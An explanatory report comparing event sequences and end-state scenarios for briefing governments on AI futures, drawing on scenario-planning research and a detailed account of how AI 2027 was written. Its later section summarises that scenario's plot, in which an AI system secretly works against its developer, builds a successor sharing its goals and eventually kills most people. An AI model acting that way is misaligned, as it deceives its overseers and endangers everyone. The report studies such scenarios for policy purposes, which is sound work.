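# Event sequences and end-state scenarios in presenting AI futures to decision-makers

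## The two formats and the words used for them

Event sequences and end-state scenarios are two formats for describing the future to decision-makers. An event sequence describes the future as a dated or ordered chain of events, each leading to the next. An end-state scenario describes the world at a chosen future date, with little or nothing on how it got there. Military planners began to use such accounts systematically in the 1950s, oil companies took them up around 1970, and governments and international bodies now commission them on subjects from climate to regional planning.

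Publications about the future of AI use both event sequences and end-state scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group, follows a fictional American AI company from mid-2025 onwards, at times month by month. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, instead described several different worlds in 2030. People in the field call both kinds of document "scenarios". A minister who confuses the two may look for the most likely of the 2030 worlds when nobody has ranked them, or mistake a date in a story for a deadline.

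### One future, written twice

The contrast is easiest to see when a single future appears in both forms. This one is pure invention. As an event sequence it might run:

> In March 2028 a software company releases an AI agent that can run a hospital's purchasing without staff. By autumn forty hospitals use it, because the health ministry has frozen hiring. In January 2029 a faulty update makes the agent cancel orders for dialysis supplies, and two patients die. The minister must either suspend the agents or keep them and require a human signature on large orders. She keeps them, because most of the hospitals' purchasing staff have left. With its sales safe, the company buys its only serious rival that summer. In 2030 it doubles its price, and the hospitals pay the higher price.

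As an end-state scenario:

> It is December 2030. One company's AI agents do the purchasing for almost every hospital in the country, and the company sets the price. Hospitals employ few buyers of their own. Those who remain approve large orders, usually within seconds, and most have never negotiated a contract. The health ministry can inspect the agents' records but has no second supplier to turn to. Hospitals waste less stock than they did in 2027, and patients wait slightly less for routine operations. Public trust in the system is low. Small firms sell extra features for the dominant product, and none tries to replace it.

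The event sequence includes reasons for what happens. Hospitals adopt the agent because of the hiring freeze, and the minister keeps it because the buyers have gone. A reader can dispute either link, which also casts doubt on whatever depends on it. The minister's choice in January 2029 is a branch point, a place where a decision or chance event could change the course of the sequence. If she had suspended the agents, the rival might have survived.

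The end-state scenario does not mention a merger, and its description of a single supplier would hold just as well if the supplier had come about through a government tender or a competitor's bankruptcy. But the prices, staffing, waiting times and public trust it describes must all be able to exist together in the same month.

Authors usually write end-state scenarios in sets and vary them by critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly and whose outcomes are unknown. In the hospital case these might be the number of suppliers (one or several) and whether hospitals keep staff who can buy without the software. Two factors with two outcomes each give four worlds. The ministry can then stress-test a policy, such as a subsidy for a second supplier, by checking how it performs in each world. Backcasting connects the two formats because the author starts from an end state, such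 as the world with several suppliers and skilled buyers, and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

### How one word came to cover both

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank, brought the word "scenario" into planning, using it to mean a course of events. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the film term because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. Defence analysts around him used the word in the same way. *Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967), a RAND paper, gives its usual meaning as the political and military events leading up to a crisis.

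Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave the classic definition of scenarios in *The Year 2000* (1967). Aligica quotes it in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*: scenarios are "hypothetical sequences of events" meant to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. Goeminne and Mutombo explain in *The Field of Scenarios* that Kahn and Wiener used a separate term, image of the future, for a portrait of affairs at a specified date or period, whereas a scenario was a "future history" with its key events, decisions and turning points. The 1967 book also makes this distinction in the phrase "alternative futures and scenarios that lead to them by alternative routes". Kahn thought it was worth writing out the route because doing so forces an analyst to deal with details and dynamics that can be skipped in an abstract treatment.

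He and Wiener also wrote end states. Their article in the *Daedalus* issue *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) projected long-running trends to a "standard world" and described several "canonical variations" on it. Fosbrook (2017) explains in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, a history of the method, that the world grew more integrated in some variations and turned inward or fell into greater disarray in others. The pioneers therefore worked in both formats and had separate words for them.

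Companies blurred the distinction between event sequences and end states. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, began his 1985 article *Scenarios* with the failure of forecasts, which had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s and then went badly wrong. Firms wanted instead a setting in which to try out their decisions. Peter Schwartz, who popularised Shell's approach, wrote of "alternative future environments", and the business economist Michael Porter, in *Competitive Advantage* (1985), defined a scenario as an internally consistent view of what the future might turn out to be. Kahn had also wanted consistency, but a picture with no events in it can meet Porter's definition and not Kahn's.

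A technique in an appendix to Schwartz's 1991 book then helped the picture to spread. Schwartz crossed two uncertainties to make a grid of four squares, each a different future. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, credit the grid with carrying the method to a mass professional audience, since a facilitator could demonstrate it quickly. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, called the grid a very good technique but complained that consultants and organisations had made it the default for all their scenario work.

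Event sequences never quite disappeared, though. As Goeminne and Mutombo describe it, Schwartz's last step is to flesh out each square, often as a narrative with a plausible sequence of events, so the end state comes before the route to it. The best-known political exercise in the Shell tradition was the Mont Fleur workshops, held in South Africa as apartheid was ending. They produced four stories, with names like "Ostrich" and "Icarus", that Spaniol and Rowland treat as pathways the country might take.

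Spaniol and Rowland also counted the words used to define scenarios. They searched planning literature going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", and kept 77 definitions. "Future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "plausible" 19, "story" 18, "event" 17, "consistent" 16 and "state" 12. They conclude that the field's much-lamented confusion over the definition is largely a myth, and that a scenario is a plausible story or description of the future that belongs to a set of differing alternatives. That may be right, but most of their texts come from the Shell tradition, and the composite definition fits a chain of events and a portrait of 2030 equally well. It therefore leaves open the distinction that matters most to someone reading a briefing.

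### Chains, snapshots and other ways of sorting

In 2003, Philip van Notten and three colleagues published a typology that treats the difference between the two formats as a characteristic in its own right. They call a scenario that describes a development a "chain" and one that describes a moment a "snapshot", terms that Hughes takes up in a review of scenario typologies. A chain is an event sequence, and a snapshot is an end-state scenario. A snapshot still implies some history, but its author does not have to write that history down.

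The distinction between chain and snapshot scenarios is one of many in van Notten's scheme. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) summarises the scheme under three themes: why people run the project, how they run it, and what the scenarios contain. Chain or snapshot falls under content, so two teams with the same goal and working method could still produce scenarios in different formats. Knowing that a ministry held workshops or used a model is therefore not enough to tell which format it chose.

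Bishop, Hines and Collins sorted scenario methods by technique. Their list, as reproduced on FoAM's wiki page *scenario methods*, has eight families, one of which is called "event sequences". That family is narrower than the term as used in this report. It includes techniques such as the probability tree, which gives a probability for every branch at each branch point. The two-uncertainty grid and backcasting belong to two other families, but an author may use any of these techniques to produce a chain of events, a snapshot of an end state or something in between.

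### Likelihood and purpose are separate choices

Event sequences and end states can each be presented as forecasts, with probabilities, or as hypotheticals, without them. Kahn's sequences were strictly hypothetical, and Millett (2014) notes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn therefore had no use for probabilities in them. A probability tree, by contrast, is a sequence with probabilities attached. For an end state such as the single-supplier hospital world, an analyst could give a 20 per cent chance, or no figure at all, without changing the description.

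Dates need care because a date in a story can be the modal date, when an event is most likely to happen, or the median date, by which it is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives the purchasing agent a 30 per cent chance of appearing in 2028 and 15 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, then spreads the rest thinly over later years. The modal year is 2028. The median year is 2030, because the chances add up to 45 per cent by the end of 2029 and 60 per cent by the end of 2030. A story in which the agent appears in 2028 is faithful to this forecast, even though the forecaster thinks it will probably appear later.

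People also confuse a scenario's format with its purpose. Börjeson and colleagues sort scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Each kind can be presented as an event sequence or an end-state scenario. For example, the single-supplier world might be an analyst's best guess about 2030 or one of four worlds that a ministry wants to be ready for, and the world with several suppliers might be the government's goal.

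Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* reports a similar division among schools of practice. The Shell school works from plausibility, the French school *La Prospective* works from preference, and a school that modifies statistical trends works from probability. Goeminne and Mutombo stress that real studies are often hybrids. They also describe the "what-if" study, a group of forecasts that diverge at one specified event, where no forecast is necessarily the most likely.

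The word "expected" is ambiguous, because the likeliest single story can still be very unlikely to come true. Kahn and Wiener called their main projection "surprise-free", meaning, in their *Daedalus* article, that it seemed "less surprising than any other specific possibility". Kahn added, in a passage that Fosbrook quotes, that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years went by without many political and technological surprises.

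### Indicators, signposts and triggers

Whichever format is used, someone will want to know which future is arriving. An indicator is something observable that people track to help answer that question, such as the share of hospitals that let agents place orders. A signpost is an indicator tied in advance to a stated conclusion. For example, the ministry's analysts might agree in 2028 that if the two largest suppliers merge, they will conclude that the single-supplier world is on its way. A trigger is a value of an indicator at which people take an agreed action. For example, the ministry might open a tender for a second system when one company's share of hospital purchasing passes 60 per cent. One measurement can be both a signpost and a trigger if somebody has written down both the conclusion and the action.

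Indicators differ in diagnostic value, which is how much more likely an indicator is to appear in one future than in the others. In the hospital example, rising use of purchasing agents has almost no diagnostic value, because use rises in all four worlds. A merger with a 60 per cent chance of happening on the way to the single-supplier world and a 10 per cent chance on the way to the others is well worth watching, because it is six times as likely in the first case.

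### Four accounts of AI

Two more documents are among the most important for AI briefings. *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a recommended course of events. In 2026, the OECD, the policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a set of possible AI trajectories to 2030.

Most of the four mix the two formats. *AI 2027* branches into two endings, each describing a different world. The UK's 2030 worlds differ in how several critical uncertainties turn out, and come with short accounts of the years before. The OECD calls its scenarios trajectories, but they differ mainly in what AI systems can do in 2030.

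| Account | Format | Probability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Event sequence with two endings | Forecast ranges for the dates of milestones; none for the story as a whole | Expected: its authors' view of a likely course when they wrote it |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Event sequence leading to a chosen end | A separate matter: a wanted course need not be a likely one | Wanted |
| UK *AI Scenarios 2030* | Set of end states, with some events leading up to them | None | Possible: worlds for stress-testing policy |
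| OECD trajectories (2026) | Mixed: rates of progress, described by where they lead in 2030 | None for any one trajectory | Possible |

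## Choosing a format for the decision at hand

An event sequence suits a decision whose success depends on the order of events, while an end-state scenario suits one that has to work under certain conditions, however they came about. No experiment has tested a rule for matching formats to decisions, so any such rule is based mostly on what each format contains and leaves out.

### Four questions about the decision

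An event sequence is useful when a decision depends on timing, so that an action would work at one moment and fail at another. For example, a law that makes AI companies report dangerous test results does far more good before the first serious accident than after it. A description of 2030 can leave out whether the law or the accident came first, but an event sequence has to include the order, which lets readers see what an earlier law would have changed. Many decisions do not depend on order, and for them dates are a distraction. Officials may spend an hour on whether a milestone falls in 2028 or 2029 when their budget would be the same in either case.

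Whether a decision can be undone affects the number of futures a briefing should include more than it affects the format. A ministry that licenses an AI tutor for one school year can work from a single account of the likely course of events, because it can drop the tutor if it disappoints. A ministry considering closing its teacher-training colleges could not quickly get the staff back, so it needs to see how the closure would turn out in several futures, including some it thinks unlikely. Irreversible decisions also have a last moment at which waiting is still possible, and an analyst needs an event sequence to find it.

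The choice of format depends partly on how long the decision's effects will take to arrive, which can be years after the minister signs. Every link in a sequence can fail, so a ten-year chain of AI events will almost certainly go wrong somewhere, and a plan that relies on a late link will go wrong with it. A set of end states is also guesswork, but it does not depend on any one route and deliberately covers a range of outcomes.

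The choice of format depends on whether the decision-maker can change the path or only adapt to the result, and this may differ between two governments facing the same event. A government with a leading AI developer on its territory can license, subsidise or stop that company, so it needs an event sequence that shows the branch points at which it could act. A government with no such company will mostly live with what others build, and gets more from several end-state scenarios describing the world it may face.

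Parts of the same decision can favour different formats. A ministry planning power lines for AI data centres has to look ten years ahead, which favours end states, and build in the right order, which favours a sequence. It does better to use end states to choose how much capacity to build and a sequence to choose which line to build first.

Three AI decisions give quite different answers:

| Decision | Does timing matter? | Can the decision-maker undo it? | How far does it reach? | Can the decision-maker change the path? | Format |
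|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year skills budget | Not to the year | Course places yes, new colleges hardly | Ten years | Very little | Set of end states |
| Emergency power to halt a training run | To the hour | A halt yes, the theft of a model no | Days or weeks at each use | Yes | Several event sequences |
| Date for a treaty negotiation | Timing is the decision | Talks can restart, but nobody recovers lost time | Several years | Partly, along with other governments | A chosen end state, then sequences |

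### A ten-year skills budget

Suppose an education ministry has to divide its money for 2027 to 2036 among retraining courses, new technical colleges and general schooling. A college approved in 2027 might open in 2031 and, with three-year courses, produce its first graduates in 2034. The ministry therefore needs to know about the labour market of the mid-2030s, and it has almost no influence over how AI will have changed that market by then.

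Its analysts might write three end states for 2036. In "Few Beginners", AI agents do most clerical work and programming, and employers rarely hire people straight from college. In "Human Signature", AI tools are just as common, but the law requires a qualified person to approve their work, so employers want accountants and engineers who can find mistakes. In "Retreat", companies have given up on AI agents after expensive failures and cannot find enough clerks and programmers because colleges stopped training them.

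The ministry can test each option against the three worlds. Extra places on programming courses help in Retreat but do little in the other two. Colleges that specialise in checking AI output do well in Human Signature. Colleges that can change what they teach within a year are never the best choice, but they do tolerably in all three worlds. If the ministry cannot rank the worlds, it has a good reason to fund the colleges that can change.

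An event sequence would serve this decision badly. If it placed the automation of bookkeeping in 2029, the minister might close the bookkeeping courses in 2028, and if automation then came in 2033, the country would be short of bookkeepers for years. The end states, however, leave out the period before 2036. A wave of redundancies in 2030 could use up the retraining money by 2032, and a ministry with only the 2036 descriptions would not have planned for it. Describing each world at two dates, say 2031 and 2036, solves most of this problem without a full sequence of events.

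### An emergency power to halt a training run

A training run is the period, often weeks or months, in which a developer's computers produce a new AI model from data. Suppose a government is drafting a law that would let a regulator order a company to stop one. An end-state scenario might include the sentence "The regulator can halt dangerous training runs", and nobody could tell from it whether the power would work. An invented sequence is more useful:

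> On Monday, testers at an AI company find that a half-trained model can break into well-defended computer networks. They tell their managers on Tuesday. The company's lawyers take until Friday to conclude that the law requires a report. The report reaches the regulator at five in the afternoon, when the only official who can sign a halt order is on a long flight. She signs on Saturday. The company stops the run within an hour, but an engineer had already copied the model to a second data centre on Wednesday, and the order does not cover copies.

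The drafters can find three faults in their law here. It sets no deadline for reporting, names no deputy who can sign, and does not cover copies of the model. They would probably have missed all three in a debate about whether the regulator should have the power.

A drafter needs more than one sequence, because someone who has read only this one will write a law for slow companies and absent officials. A second might concern a false alarm, in which the regulator stops a run for three weeks because of a faulty test, a court criticises the decision, and the next official waits too long. A third might follow a company that refuses to obey. Reversibility matters in all of them. A company can usually resume training from a saved copy, losing some time and money, but nobody can take back a model that thieves have copied. This difference is an argument for letting the regulator act on fairly weak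 evidence, as long as halts are short and reviews are quick.

End states help answer a separate question, whether the power will still be worth having in 2035. It may not be if most training by then takes place abroad or at many small sites unknown to inspectors.

### The date for a treaty negotiation

For a government that wants a treaty limiting the most dangerous AI systems, the main question may be when to open talks. If talks start too early, negotiators do not yet know what to limit, and if they start too late, the leading countries have more to give up.

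Backcasting fits this decision, so the briefing starts from an end state in which the treaty is in force and inspectors are at work. The deadline depends on how much risk the governments will accept. Forecasters might give 2033 as the median arrival date for the systems in question and still see a one-in-four chance that they arrive before 2031. Governments that will accept that risk, but no more, need the treaty in force by January 2031. If ratification takes eighteen months, they must sign by July 2029, and if talks take two years, they must open them by July 2027. If preparation takes six months, they must send invitations by January 2027. A government that planned around the median date would send them two years later.

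The backward calculation contains only the steps that the governments intend, so the analyst still has to run the sequence forwards and look for branch points that other people control. A rival may read the invitation as a sign that limits are coming and hurry to finish its most powerful systems first. An election may replace the treaty's main sponsor halfway through the talks, or the inspection method may fail its first trial. For each of these, the government can decide beforehand whether to delay, go on with fewer countries or settle for a weaker text, and what would trigger that choice, so that it does not have to reopen the argument during a crisis.

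### What a day with end states did to transport planners

Most of the evidence from working planners concerns end states. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that had to choose investments for the next thirty years. The agencies invited shippers, hauliers, government planners and other experts, some of them chief executives. The researchers wrote four scenarios using the grid method that Schwartz popularised. Each expert read one, a detailed narrative with charts, and judged the investments in a group that had read the same scenario. That afternoon all the groups met, watched a video of each scenario and compared their judgments. The experts answered the same questionnaire before reading anything, after working with one scenario,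 and after seeing all four.

At a seaport, the experts gave yes-or-no advice on 15 investments and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. Average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it, which does not support the hope, common among scenario planners, that their method cures overconfidence. But nearly 70 per cent of the individual judgments had changed. The average would stay the same if an expert went from 90 per cent sure that the port should build a rail link to 90 per cent sure that it should not. At a state transport department, the spread of confidence also hardly changed, but the share of advice in favour of building fell from 80 to 73 per cent.

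Judgments that changed after the first, single scenario tended to move in the direction it favoured. Among the changed judgments at the port, 63 per cent of those about investments that suited the scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgments. Of those about investments that the scenario made wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. One scenario was enough to shift the advice, even though the researchers had asked about the next thirty years, whatever they might bring.

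Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation, which makes this result stronger than the others in that respect. But they classed an investment as useful or wasteful by the votes of the group that had read the scenario, so they measured some of the same opinions twice. Even so, the risk for a minister who receives a single picture of 2030 is clear. A single event sequence may well have the same effect, though the workshops did not include one.

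Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgments after one scenario, about half the rate for the whole group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario may need strong arguments for why and how it could happen before it changes experienced executives' minds. If they are right, a briefer with a confident audience should include some of the events leading to each end state, even when the decision calls for end-state scenarios.

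The third workshop, at a federal agency, concerned flexibility. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, 27 experts chose among four strategies. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. The share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

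This is the finding scenario planners would most like to quote, but it needs care. Because the workshops served real planning, the researchers could not run a control group that spent the day discussing infrastructure without scenarios. The experts read in the questionnaire that the strategies differed in flexibility, and they spent part of the afternoon discussion looking for investments that would do well in every scenario, so they may have learned which answer the organisers favoured. The 351 pairs of choices came from only 27 people, who did not have to answer for their advice and used the scenarios only once. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) recommends that companies make scenario planning a permanent capability and link it to their other processes, whereas these experts had one day with a brochure and a video.

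A shift towards flexibility would help with the skills budget, where it might mean funding colleges without fixing their courses for a decade. It could do harm in an emergency, because an official who wants to keep her options open may fail to act.

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) had a larger sample of 170 people from ten organisations. After similar workshops, participants reported being more inclined to decide by intuition. The researchers had predicted this and saw it as useful in a fast-changing business. Civil servants may find it less useful, since they often have to explain their decisions to auditors or a court, and the paper lists difficulty explaining one's reasoning as a drawback of the intuitive style.

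### Students, scenarios and confidence

Two earlier experiments with students reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993 Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, a sign that they had become less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario felt more confident than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios felt no less confident than those who read one.

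The experiments differed in many ways that could affect their results. Schoemaker's students chose issues from their own work or home lives, looked one to five years ahead, and in some tasks wrote scenarios over a week. Kuhn and Sniezek's participants read about a paragraph on a public issue and finished within 45 minutes. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group.

The two papers also measured different things. Crawford's doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (2021), includes a systematic review of such experiments. It separates confidence from uncertainty, meaning the width of the range in which a person expects the true value to fall. Her account does not reconcile the papers. Kuhn and Sniezek's readers gave narrower ranges after one scenario and wider ranges after a high and a low one, whereas Schoemaker's students gave wider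 ranges after one scenario and narrower ranges after writing two extreme ones, perhaps because they did not believe the extremes.

Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment shows that a person can widen a forecast range and feel surer at the same time. A briefer who asks "How confident are you?" after presenting four end states may therefore get a reassuring answer that means little. It is better to ask, both before and after the briefing, for a range, such as the earliest and latest year in which an official expects half of all office workers to use AI agents daily.

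The experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* give another reason for caution with sets of end states. People who saw both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario made more extreme forecasts from each, and were more confident in them. Neither scenario should affect what a person concludes from the other, because they describe different worlds. A set with one very good world and one very bad world may therefore leave a minister with exaggerated ideas of both.

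### Imagining the steps and imagining the result

A comparison from psychology looks closer to the choice between formats. Pham and Taylor (1999) asked first-year students to spend some time each day, for five to seven days before an exam, imagining either the steps to a good grade, such as studying well, or having the grade. Another group imagined both, and a control group only kept track of their studying. Students who imagined the steps studied more and got better grades, and the researchers attributed the gain in grades to better planning and less anxiety. Taylor, Pham and colleagues (1998) had described a similar pattern across several studies. Imagining how to reach a goal, or how a stressful event would unfold, helped people, but imagining success did not. *Process Versus Outcome Thought Focus and Advertising* reports that people who thought about process while looking at a printed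 advertisement were also more willing to act on it than people who thought about results.

Research on mental simulation gives reason to be cautious about concluding that event sequences make better briefings. In *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021) pooled 123 comparisons from 94 randomised studies, with 5,685 participants, in which one group imagined some future behaviour and another did not. Overall, imagining improved what people then did by 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Imagining the steps alone gave an improvement of 0.17, but this came from only five comparisons and the margin of error included zero. Imagining the desired outcome alone gave 0.23, from fifteen comparisons. Imagining the desired outcome and then an obstacle in the way gave the largest improvement of the three, 0.61, from eight comparisons.

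Even this ranking is uncertain, because the differences among the types of imagining were not statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not show that imagining steps works better than imagining results. It gives a modest hint in favour of combining them, which is roughly what a treaty planner does by starting from the treaty in force and asking what could prevent it. *On the Dangers of Overthinking* (Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski, 2025), a later study of Polish psychology students, weakens that hint. The researchers expected students who described both their goal and the obstacles to benefit from letting their minds wander to the examination. Instead, among these students, those whose minds wandered to it most often got especially low grades. The researchers observed the students' habits of thought and did not assign them, so the study cannot establish a cause.

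Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in *Back to the Future* (1989), studied something closer to backcasting. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was certain and whether it was in the past or the future. People who took the event as certain gave longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons were specific happenings. Placing the event in the past rather than the future made little difference by itself. For the treaty, this favours telling a team "It is 2031 and the treaty has collapsed. Why?" over asking whether it might collapse. The answers are likely to contain more events from which to build a sequence, though not necessarily the right ones, because the experiments did not test whether people's explanations were correct.

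### How far the findings carry over to governments

A student preparing for an examination is in an unusually simple position because she wants the result, controls most of the steps, has taken examinations before, and learns within days whether her preparation worked. In government, the minister who reads the briefing seldom carries out the plan, and other governments and companies may be working against it. In the review by Cole and colleagues, the participants were students in 78 per cent of the studies, and the largest group of comparisons concerned physical skills. Most comparisons that reported a delay tested people on the same day, and the average delay was under two weeks.

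An official's situation is most like the student experiments when she will carry out the steps herself. The person who signs a halt order has a known task, a clear result and a short delay, so imagining the steps may help her much as it helped the students. The skills budget is least like the experiments, because other people will take most of the steps between now and 2036. Imagining those steps is prediction, and the student experiments did not test whether imagining steps improves predictions.

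Professionals may also react differently from students. In Crawford's review, the student groups became either more or less confident after scenarios, while the one purely professional group, the transport experts, did not change on average. But the student sessions usually lasted a day or less and the workshops with professionals often ran for months, so it is unclear whether experience or duration explains the difference.

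No known experiment has given policymakers the same future once as an event sequence and once as an end state. Crawford started with 3,758 search results up to 2018 and found only 16 publications that met her criteria. She compared them by who took part, whether people wrote or only read the scenarios, and how long the sessions lasted, but not by format.

Some experiments come close to comparing event sequences with end-state scenarios. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that showed the future as either forecasts or scenarios. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose policies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases. This supports showing several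 futures to a decision-maker who cannot rank them, but the experiment compared scenarios with forecasts. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed decision-makers as well as running experiments. They studied a method that defines a scenario as a group of future states in which a proposed policy fails, so their work is relevant to how to choose end states.

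Crawford describes a 2002 experiment in which Sedor gave financial analysts event sequences showing how a company's plans would lead to higher earnings. The analysts raised their forecasts, especially when the company had been losing money. Crawford notes that most of the other statements in the material were also positive, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a minister briefed with a sequence in which the government's own plan succeeds may become too optimistic about that plan.

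A government could run the missing experiment cheaply. It would write one future as both an event sequence and an end-state scenario, as with the hospital purchasing agents, and add a plain list of the same facts as the control that the transport workshops lacked. It would then randomly assign each official to read one version, and ask all of them to make the same budget decision and give ranges for the same dates.

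## Writing a sequence of events and testing a policy against it

An author writes an event sequence by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what happens next until the sequence reaches an ending. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-documented example about AI, because the team published its background forecasts and doubts along with the story.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, team member Eli Lifland says he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

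### What happens next?

The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They had no particular ending in mind, which matters in a forecast because a writer who already knows the ending tends to pick events that lead there.

The team based the first periods mostly on existing trends, extending those for computing power, better algorithms and scores on standard tests through 2026. After that, in their scenario, AI systems speed up AI research itself, so extending past trends no longer helps much. The team dated the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to get from one to the next, then how much AI would speed them up. If people alone needed four years for a step, and AI made research fifty times faster, the step would take about a month.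 This method puts the arrival of an AI that can do all the coding of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December. The team thought this progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the scenario might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

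*AI 2027* came with five background forecasts, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress to superintelligence, the goals AI systems might have, and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that these forecasts turn a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. Lifland describes a smaller role for them. The computing forecast was ready early and went straight into the story, but the timelines and speed forecasts came later, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those two influenced the spacing of the milestones and otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. Anyone judging a sequence should therefore ask whether the forecast or the story came first, because a forecast written to explain a story is not an independent check on it.

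Choosing the most likely next event at every step produces a sequence that is calmer than the real world is likely to be. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month the most likely outcome is that it does not, so the writer leaves it out every time. But over two years the chance of at least one such event is about 52 per cent. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland suspects that they should have included more strange events, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

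### Incentives and tabletop exercises

Next, the writer checks that each actor does what its incentives suggest. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies can probably steal a model from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, only once, because OpenBrain will then tighten its security. Stealing early would get them a weak model, but the security may become too good if they wait. They decide to wait, and steal a stronger model in February 2027. Readers can dispute that reasoning, which is more useful than disputing the month.

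The team asks whether the scenario's world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If not, someone is ignoring an opportunity, and the writer should explain why. A reader commenting on the team's blog objected that the test fails for leaders who act from ego or whim, and cited American tariffs. The team does allow for actors who misjudge their interests, if the writer gives the reason. Still, the objection is a good one for anyone briefing a minister about a particular foreign leader, because that leader's past behaviour is probably a better guide than the national interest.

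In a tabletop exercise, different people play the actors, whereas a lone writer controls them all and can easily make them follow the plot. In AI exercises, players usually represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. A facilitator describes the situation, the players say what they will do, and the facilitator decides the results and moves the scenario forward in time. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 such exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and its *About Us* page invites others to run the exercise or have the team run it for them.

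Exercises are good at producing moves that the writer did not think of. They are much weaker evidence about dates, because the facilitator usually sets the pace of AI progress. If the rules have AI automating research in 2027, no player can discover that it will take until 2035. The 25 exercises are therefore better evidence for how governments and companies react in *AI 2027* than for when they have to react. The players have also seldom held the jobs they are acting out.

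### A branch point and two endings

The main branch point in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

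In the "race" ending they carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to share its goals, AI systems spread through government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control. The team first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

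Lifland says the team included a second ending partly because it shows which decisions separate success from failure, and because it kept readers from thinking the team was surer of disaster than it was. For a while they tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) within two or three months, but they could not find believable international politics that would allow a longer slowdown. Their failure is some evidence that such a slowdown would be hard to arrange, but it may also reflect what this group found believable.

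The slowdown ending depends on luck, as Lifland agrees. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI 2027 team also warned that the slowdown ending is not its recommendation. A minister shown one bad ending and one good one will take the good one as advice, so a briefer should say plainly when it is not.

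The two endings also share everything before October 2027, including the theft and the automation of research. Testing a policy against both endings therefore covers only one account of the first two and a half years. A ministry deciding how to protect AI models from theft would learn more from a branch starting in February 2027 in which the theft fails.

### What the ending depends on

A long sequence mixes claims that the ending depends on with details added for readability. A writer can tell them apart by removing each one and checking whether the ending changes. *AI 2027* includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, and nothing important would change without it.

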